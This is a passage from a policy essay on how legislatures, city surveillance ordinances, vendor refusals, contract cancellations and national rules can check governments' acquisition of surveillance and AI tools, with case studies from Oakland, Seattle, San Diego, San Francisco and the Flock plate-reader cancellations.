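A legislature doesn't need to approve every tool in advance if it can remove the ones it dislikes. Even if it never voted on a program, it can cut the funding, ban the technology or hold an investigation, and several legislatures have done so. Seattle's council began requiring approval for surveillance technology after the drone affair, and Mountain View's council ended the city's plate reader contract.

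Removing a tool is harder than withholding money for it, though. If a US program runs on existing funds, its opponents have to get a ban through both chambers of Congress, as with phone location data. The president can veto the ban, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Cutting off funds doesn't work at all if the tool is free. Staff may also already depend on the tool, as the health department's request to keep Claude suggested.

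Investigations depend on what officials are willing to disclose, at least until a committee issues a subpoena. In April 2026, Democratic lawmakers asked the Department of Homeland Security about Palantir's tools and requested a list of all the department's surveillance and analytics contractors. Their letter (Office of Rep. Goldman, 2026) quotes ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, who answered "we don't have a database" when asked whether the department kept any database that could include faces, license plates or addresses. The letter also cites news reports about Elite, a Palantir app that ICE uses to find neighborhoods to raid. Lyons's answer could be literally true if a contractor's software searches records that other bodies hold, which is one reason the lawmakers needed the list.

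Defenders of these deals can also point out that legislatures granted many of the powers involved. Congress created the Pentagon's special agreements, allowed some agencies to accept gifts and set the reporting thresholds. In 2008, it authorized the surveillance program that AT&T had been assisting and gave the companies involved retroactive immunity. Members already knew a great deal about the program when they approved it. People who want elected representatives to make these decisions have to accept that they may choose to allow surveillance.

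But a legislature that delegates a power can't foresee everything officials will do with it. A council that exempted small purchases twenty years ago was probably thinking of office supplies, so the exemption is weak evidence that its members would let police use a free system that tracks every car in the city. The 2008 vote is better evidence of consent, because Congress was considering a particular program, but the vote came almost seven years after the program began.

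### The case for letting executives move quickly

Waiting for legislative approval can do damage. In March 2020, hospitals needed to know where the ventilators were, and a debate in Parliament would not have sped up the search. After September 11, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a conference on using public-private partnerships against terrorism. They argued that partnerships were among the most effective ways for the government to draw on the country's great technological strengths in time. Supporters of intelligence contractors similarly argued that they provided a workforce that could grow quickly, according to *The Public Sphere's Private Intelligence*, an article in a Cornell student journal.

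The case for letting elected executives acquire technology without a legislative vote is stronger for AI than for most technology, because a model can be out of date before a long procurement ends. Mayors and presidents also have their own mandate from voters, who may blame them for a crime or an attack that better software could have prevented. If legislatures had to vote on every chatbot, they would have less time for more important systems.

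These are good reasons to let officials start quickly, but weaker reasons to let them continue without a vote. Western Union's wartime arrangement lasted thirty years after the war. When the NHS signed its £23.5 million contract with Palantir in December 2020, it had been using the software for about nine months. Parliament could have debated the deal while hospitals kept using the software.

Building systems in-house wouldn't necessarily make them more visible. A regional police agency in San Diego began using facial recognition while its elected supervisors barely knew about it. New Orleans's next mayor quietly planned a new list of people at risk after the city stopped using Palantir. By contrast, Baltimore's privately funded flights in 2020 came with a public contract and an outside audit. Partnerships do add some secrecy, because companies can claim trade secrets and private foundations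 can resist records requests. In-house work mainly helps a legislature because the agency has to hire engineers and pay for computers, so it is more likely to need money that members can ask about. This helps little when the budget is classified or has very broad headings.

### Can a vendor's refusal protect the public?

A company can also refuse a government request that the legislature has not addressed. Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, argued that congressional committees, courts and leakers provide only limited checks on secret operations, and that technology companies, states and foreign allies could add more. The government needs these partners, and they often have the expertise to notice when something is wrong. Unlike a leaker, a company can object to an operation without revealing any secrets. The clearest recent example involving AI is Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance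 of Americans.

But as Hegseth objected, nobody elected a technology company's executives. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that leaders of AI companies, as well as heads of state, could seize power. Giving companies more control over what governments can do with AI could therefore reduce the danger from heads of state while increasing the danger from company leaders.

Companies can also change their terms. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations but kept two. Patel doubts that AI companies will restrain national security agencies at all, because the companies have been urging the government to adopt AI and warning that regulation would slow them down. And if one company refuses, an agency can often find another, as the Pentagon did within hours. Rozenshtein, who has more faith in companies than most, still warns against relying on them to "cure any democratic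 deficits" in surveillance policy.

A company's refusal helps democratic control most when it makes an issue public, as Anthropic's did. Congress could then have settled the question itself.

Michaels would replace such private decisions with public rules. Companies would have to help with an investigation if the government followed proper legal process, and would be forbidden to help if it did not. They would also have to obey the privacy laws that bind the government. Michaels thinks many companies might welcome these rules, because they would no longer have to guess what their competitors were doing or take the blame for cooperating.

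Law has begun to replace company policy in a similar way for phone location records. Since 2020, Google had objected to any police demand for data on all the phones near a crime scene unless the police had a warrant. Tech Policy Press' *Who's Regulating Police Technology?* (2026) points out that the police in *Chatrie* got their warrant because of that policy, not because a court had required one. Google could have dropped the policy at any time. The Supreme Court's decision strongly suggests that police need a warrant whatever a company's policy is. Congress could do the same for military AI by writing Anthropic's two prohibitions into law, or it could vote them down. Either way, the limits would no longer depend on which company won the contract.

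## Which safeguards have worked?

Some US cities passed laws limiting police technology years before Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over a contract, with mixed results. These surveillance ordinances have put free and borrowed systems in front of elected legislators, which spending rules rarely do. But cities have fallen behind in reviewing the technology their laws cover, and San Diego and San Francisco have since added large exemptions.

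Much depends on whether a system has to stop if the council does nothing. If it can keep running, officials have little reason to hurry to seek approval.

### What the model law covers

The ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024) is a model surveillance ordinance for cities. A city department would need the council's approval, after a public hearing, before seeking a grant or accepting a donation for surveillance technology. It would also need approval to acquire such technology, even for free, to borrow it, to put an existing system to a new use, or to agree to share its data.

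The model's text never mentions trials or pilots, though a department that runs a vendor's cameras free for six months has surely acquired or borrowed them. San Diego's city attorney treated the free year of Flock's Nova as a trial outside the local ordinance, so a city that copies the model would do well to mention trials explicitly.

Several earlier cases would probably have gone differently under this model law. The ACLU argued that under such a law, New Orleans could not have used Palantir's software before residents knew about it. The law lists light fixtures as surveillance technology and requires a new vote for any new purpose. San Diego's police would therefore have had to return to the council before taking video from the street lights. Another clause bans contracts that exchange surveillance data for money or anything else of value, so a city's police could not buy phone locations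 from a broker or trade their own records for software.

Anyone could sue to enforce the law, and the city could not use data gathered in breach of it as evidence against anyone. A department would have 120 days to ask for approval of technology it already used. If the council had not approved the technology within 180 days of receiving the paperwork, the department would have to switch it off.

The definition of surveillance technology is so broad that, read literally, it could cover an office chatbot that summarizes a file about a named person. This breadth leaves fewer loopholes but gives the council more to review.

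Ordinances vary, but all 14 that Lawfare compared required annual reports, and all but one let the council or another body approve or reject new technology. *New CCOPS on the Beat*, an early assessment by S.T.O.P., a group that campaigns against surveillance, reported signs that the public was learning more and that cities were gaining control. Later evidence from individual cities is less encouraging.

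### Oakland and Seattle

Oakland created a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents forced the city to cut back a center linking its surveillance systems. The commission's nine volunteers review surveillance technology and advise the council, which makes the decisions.

The commission had some early successes. At its second meeting, police explained in public for the first time how they used devices that imitate a cell tower to locate phones. They had been using the devices since 2006. The commission drafted a policy that required warrants, and the council adopted it. The commission also uncovered a little-known agreement with ICE, which the council later ended.

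Oversight of license plate readers went worse. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model, some question whether Oakland's privacy commission is* (2021) reports that police kept scans for two years, although their own policy set a six-month limit. They also gave the FBI more access than the policy allowed and carried out no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. In February 2021 the privacy commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. A council committee instead told the police to hand over the missing records, but the police produced only some of them. The commission's chair, Brian Hofer, then sued the city under a clause that lets anyone enforce the ordinance.

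Oakland's chief privacy officer blamed misunderstandings and said departments were not trying to obstruct the commission. Hofer concluded that volunteers could not do the job without an inspector general, who could examine the data directly. The council could still suspend the plate readers, but it had to make that decision without records its advisers had been seeking since 2019. The commission has survived, and in June 2026 it was reviewing police annual reports and a revised plate reader policy, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026).

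Seattle's ordinance also requires the city council to approve surveillance technology, and the city has the paid staff that Oakland lacked. In 2021 its privacy office had 18 staff, three of whom worked full time on the ordinance. An inspector general reviews the police's use of these tools every year.

The Seattle Office of Inspector General's *Consolidated Risk Surveillance Usage Review 2024* (2025) shows that this kind of law can cover technology that police borrow. One of the ten technologies reviewed is a heat-sensing camera on a helicopter owned by the county sheriff. The helicopter helped Seattle police in 134 incidents in 2024. The police paid nothing for the camera, so a review triggered by spending would have missed it.

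Even so, the inspector general couldn't tell how often the helicopter crew had used the camera. For the lower-risk tools in this review, the office surveyed police experts but did not verify their answers. Some of its earlier recommendations also remained open, including one about a class of cameras that the city had approved as "without recording," though some can record.

Elected members also need to be able to use the information they receive. At an early meeting, a council committee postponed a vote on two traffic technologies partly because each report ran to 150 dense pages, according to Government Technology.

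In March 2026, Seattle's mayor, Katie Wilson, paused the expansion of the police camera pilot and ordered an audit of it, according to The Seattle Medium's *Wilson Pauses CCTV Expansion, Orders Audit As Councilmembers Urge Quick Review* (2026). The existing cameras stayed on. Wilson wanted the Policing Project, which had audited Baltimore's surveillance planes, to do the audit, but critics objected to the group's funders and record, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Who's Keeping an Eye on Seattle's Surveillance Cameras* (2026).

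### San Diego's backlog

San Diego's ordinance covers existing technology as well as new purchases, and the city had more than 300 systems to review. The grace period for these systems was due to end in September 2023. That July, with no reviews finished, the council voted unanimously to extend it by three years (Wray, 2023, *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*). StateScoop reported that the city needed to review seven or eight systems a month to meet the new deadline. By January 2024 it had finished one review, of the street-light cameras and plate readers, which took eight months.

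San Diego officials said the law's wording made it hard to apply. Advocates replied that the city had not produced a list of its technologies or filled a long-vacant seat on the privacy board, according to The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024). By July 2024 the board had too few members to meet. KPBS's *San Diego's surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* (2024) reports that privacy advocates blamed Mayor Todd Gloria. Whatever the reason for the vacancies, a mayor who controls appointments can halt a review body without changing the law.

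Gloria proposed narrowing the ordinance, and in January 2024 the council voted 6–2 for a revised version, KPBS (2024) reported. The changes exempted security cameras at public facilities, city staff on federal task forces, and a police database whose information US Customs and Border Protection can also see, according to Courthouse News. The camera exemption is sensible, since few residents would want a hearing about a camera in a city garage. Exempting databases is riskier, because AI can find much more in the same records than officers could when the city began keeping them.

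The board has since resumed its work but still struggles to find out how well the technology performs. In *San Diego Police Department's 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025), the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board complained that the police lacked a proper audit process and gave only high-level figures that were hard to verify. It recommended that the council approve the police report with changes.

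### San Francisco's year of use before approval

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance required the Board of Supervisors to approve a policy for each surveillance technology before a department acquired it. On March 5, 2024, voters changed this requirement for the police by passing Proposition E with 54% of the vote.

Police can now acquire and use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they send the supervisors a proposed policy. They can then keep using it unless the supervisors disapprove the policy by ordinance, according to Cabrera (2024), in *Implementation of Proposition E*, a memo from the city attorney's office. Police drones and public safety cameras are exempt even from the requirement to submit a policy.

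Before the measure passed, supervisors could block a new tool by not voting for it. Now a tool stays in use unless they pass an ordinance against it, which the mayor can veto. Cabrera adds that the supervisors cannot amend this part of the measure.

A member of the mayor's staff described Proposition E as giving police a "one-year pilot period to experiment," according to Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco*. Gaps in the rules have let police elsewhere start trials without a vote, but in San Francisco voters approved the practice. Their approval is stronger consent than an old spending threshold provides. However, they approved a general rule, not a particular system, and few could have known what AI the police would be able to try under it in later years.

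The San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) found that 31 technologies in use when the city's surveillance ordinance passed still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. The ordinance let departments keep using existing technology until the supervisors reached a decision, so delays did not interrupt its use. The city had established 53 policies by August 2024, with one full-time employee to administer the law.

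The auditors also thought the city was directing that effort poorly. A device that anonymously counts people entering a park went through the same process as a drone capable of facial recognition. Meanwhile, the district attorney had exempted 26 technologies and the sheriff 22, because California law limits a city's power over those offices.

San José, whose privacy and AI team had four full-time employees and one part-time employee, sorts proposals by risk. Staff can approve low-risk tools quickly, and only high-risk tools go to the city council. Its annual reports are also more useful than San Francisco's. In 2023 San José reported that 64% of its gunshot detection alerts were correct and 19% were false alarms, while San Francisco's police reported only how many alerts their system had produced.

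The auditors urged San Francisco to amend its ordinance along similar lines. The supervisors disagreed, saying that city staff already considered risk in practice. Sorting by risk seems the best answer to backlogs like San Diego's, but it gives whoever does the sorting a lot of power. A council would need to see the list of low-risk approvals and be able to review any of them itself.

### City reviews that ignore the price

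San Francisco departments must check whether a product counts as surveillance technology before they start buying it. The city's ordinance also covers free products, but a department that gets a product for free may never make that check.

AI reviews have the same weakness. Three of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had set up a separate review for AI, which could cover free and cheap tools. An employee who wants a tool fills in a form or contacts IT specialists, who assess its risks. Some cities add conditions for high-risk tools, such as public reporting or regular monitoring.

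One city built its AI review into an online purchasing system that all requests pass through. An employee there was "pretty confident" that it would catch any AI system. Most of the other cities had no such system, and their IT staff got involved only when a formal competition for a contract began. Reviewers in those cities depended on employees to report the free tools they used.

A city could supplement its review by asking every department once a year which AI tools its staff use. This would also catch AI features that vendors have added to existing software. IT staff carry out these reviews rather than elected members, so the reviews help a council only if it receives the results.

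### Ending a contract

The simplest safeguard local governments have is to stop a contract, and many did so in 2025. EFF counted at least 23 jurisdictions that had ended or rejected contracts for Flock's license plate readers since February. By March 2026 at least 42 had ended or paused their contracts, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026).

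The two counts measure different things, and EFF's is somewhat generous because it includes Denver, where the mayor kept the cameras on after the council rejected an extension. The cancellations are also few relative to the size of Flock's national network.

Cities gave various reasons. Austin let its camera pilot expire on July 1, 2025, after residents objected to a national network that immigration agents could use. Oak Park, Illinois, canceled eight cameras after an audit found weak safeguards. EFF says San Marcos, Texas, asked for evidence that the cameras worked and got none. But a San Marcos council member, writing in the Texas Observer, put more weight on privacy and immigration enforcement than on whether the cameras worked, and said members' motives varied.

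Austin and San Marcos could let their agreements expire, so opponents didn't have to pass a ban. This safeguard fails if officials can extend the contract without the council, as Denver's mayor did.

Ending a contract doesn't always switch off the equipment. According to the Berkeley board, Flock reactivated a camera in Eugene, Oregon, after the police had ordered it shut down, and the police learned of it from a resident.

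Other cities kept license plate readers. Denver moved to Axon, and Fitchburg's mayor told Lee that the city objected to Flock's data sharing, not the technology. Dunwoody and Oakland stayed with Flock on revised terms, which Oakland approved in a contested 7–1 vote.

Replacing a vendor restores some oversight if elected members get to vote on the new contract, as Denver's did. Whether they keep control afterward depends on the terms, and the Berkeley board's review of a proposed Flock agreement shows which ones a council should look for. The agreement let Flock upgrade its platform without the city's consent and keep anonymized data forever. The city could leave early only if Flock closed down or failed to fix a serious breach within 30 days. None of the police department's reports on the technology had disclosed these terms, and the board received the agreement less than 27 hours before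 it met.

The board blamed the same kind of upgrade clause for unauthorized searches in Mountain View. A statewide search setting was on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras, and more than 250 California agencies ran about 600,000 unauthorized searches. The searches continued for over a year because nobody was checking the access logs. For Berkeley, the board recommended monthly log checks, financial penalties for unauthorized sharing, and a right for the city to leave the contract on reasonable notice. Keeping Flock on those terms would give a council more control than switching to another vendor without checking the contract.

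Berkeley's case also exposed a weakness in surveillance ordinances. The city had assessed plate readers, fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones one at a time. On Flock's platform, police could identify a car by its plate, pull up nearby cameras and send a drone after it. As far as the board knew, nobody had assessed the combined system. This gap will matter more as AI gets better at linking separate tools.

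### National rules

National governments have mostly tried to improve contracts and publish records. Neither gives legislators a vote.

In June 2026 GSA proposed a rule that would add an AI clause to its contracts. The proposal drew more than 75 comments by the August deadline, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). One trade group complained that contractors can't guarantee a model is neutral, stop AI providers' staff from reviewing content, or disclose as many of a model's intermediate steps as the clause would require.

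The main dispute is over who should be responsible. Palantir runs other companies' models on its platform and says it can't answer for how they behave. Nvidia objects that the duties could fall on the publisher of an open model, which anyone can download, even if that publisher has never dealt with the government. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and some companies warned that they might sell to agencies through other channels.

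These companies have a commercial interest in lighter obligations, but a clause that nobody can comply with would only leave agencies with fewer suppliers. Yet if neither the seller nor the developer is responsible, an agency has nobody to hold to account when a model fails. The rule was still a proposal when the comment period closed.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, that directs federal agencies to guard against dependence on a single vendor, for example by making sure they can move their data elsewhere. It also directs them to stop vendors from training public models on nonpublic government data without consent. It doesn't cover national security systems. Its requirements took effect around the start of October 2025, about two months after GSA announced the first one-dollar chatbot deal. A later administration can withdraw such a memorandum,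 as the Trump administration did with an earlier one on AI.

Britain's public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, requires central government departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with people directly. The requirement depends on what a tool does, so it can apply to tools the government gets for free. The government made the register compulsory in February 2024, through policy rather than statute. Almost a year later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records, so an MP relying on the register at that point would have missed much of the government's AI.

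The EU's AI Act goes further by making registration a legal duty. Public authorities must register their use of most "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets benefits, and may not use one that its provider has failed to register. The act covers systems supplied "in return for payment or free of charge." It also limits real-world tests of high-risk systems that are not yet on the market to six months, which can be extended once by another six months.

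The EU AI Act's register of high-risk systems keeps many of the most sensitive uses out of public view. Police, migration and border systems go into a section that only regulators can see, and systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes fall outside the act. Registration was due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, the register would have been running for only four months by December 2026, too short to judge it.

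### Which safeguards reach which route

| Route | Safeguards that can reach it | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| Free trial or pilot | Surveillance ordinance; AI review; firm end date | Exemptions for trials, and free tools that staff never report |
| Gift or loan | Surveillance ordinance; council vote on gifts | Approval after use begins, and services a private foundation buys |
| Cheap or cooperative purchase | AI review; surveillance ordinance | Old contract terms that say nothing about AI |
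| New feature or new use of an existing system | Vote on new uses; contract that requires the city's consent to upgrades | Settings nobody checks, and tools assessed one at a time |
| Paying with public data | Data protection law; the model law's ban | Secret contracts, and knowledge the vendor keeps |
| Buying from data brokers | The model law's ban, for cities; state laws such as Montana's | Federal agencies |
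| One-dollar federal license | M-25-22; GSA's clause, if adopted | No request for money that would prompt Congress to ask questions |
| Special military agreement | Notice to congressional committees for the largest deals | No duty to report what the AI may do |
| Memorandum or unpaid cooperation | Public register, once a tool is in use | No vote until officials ask for money |
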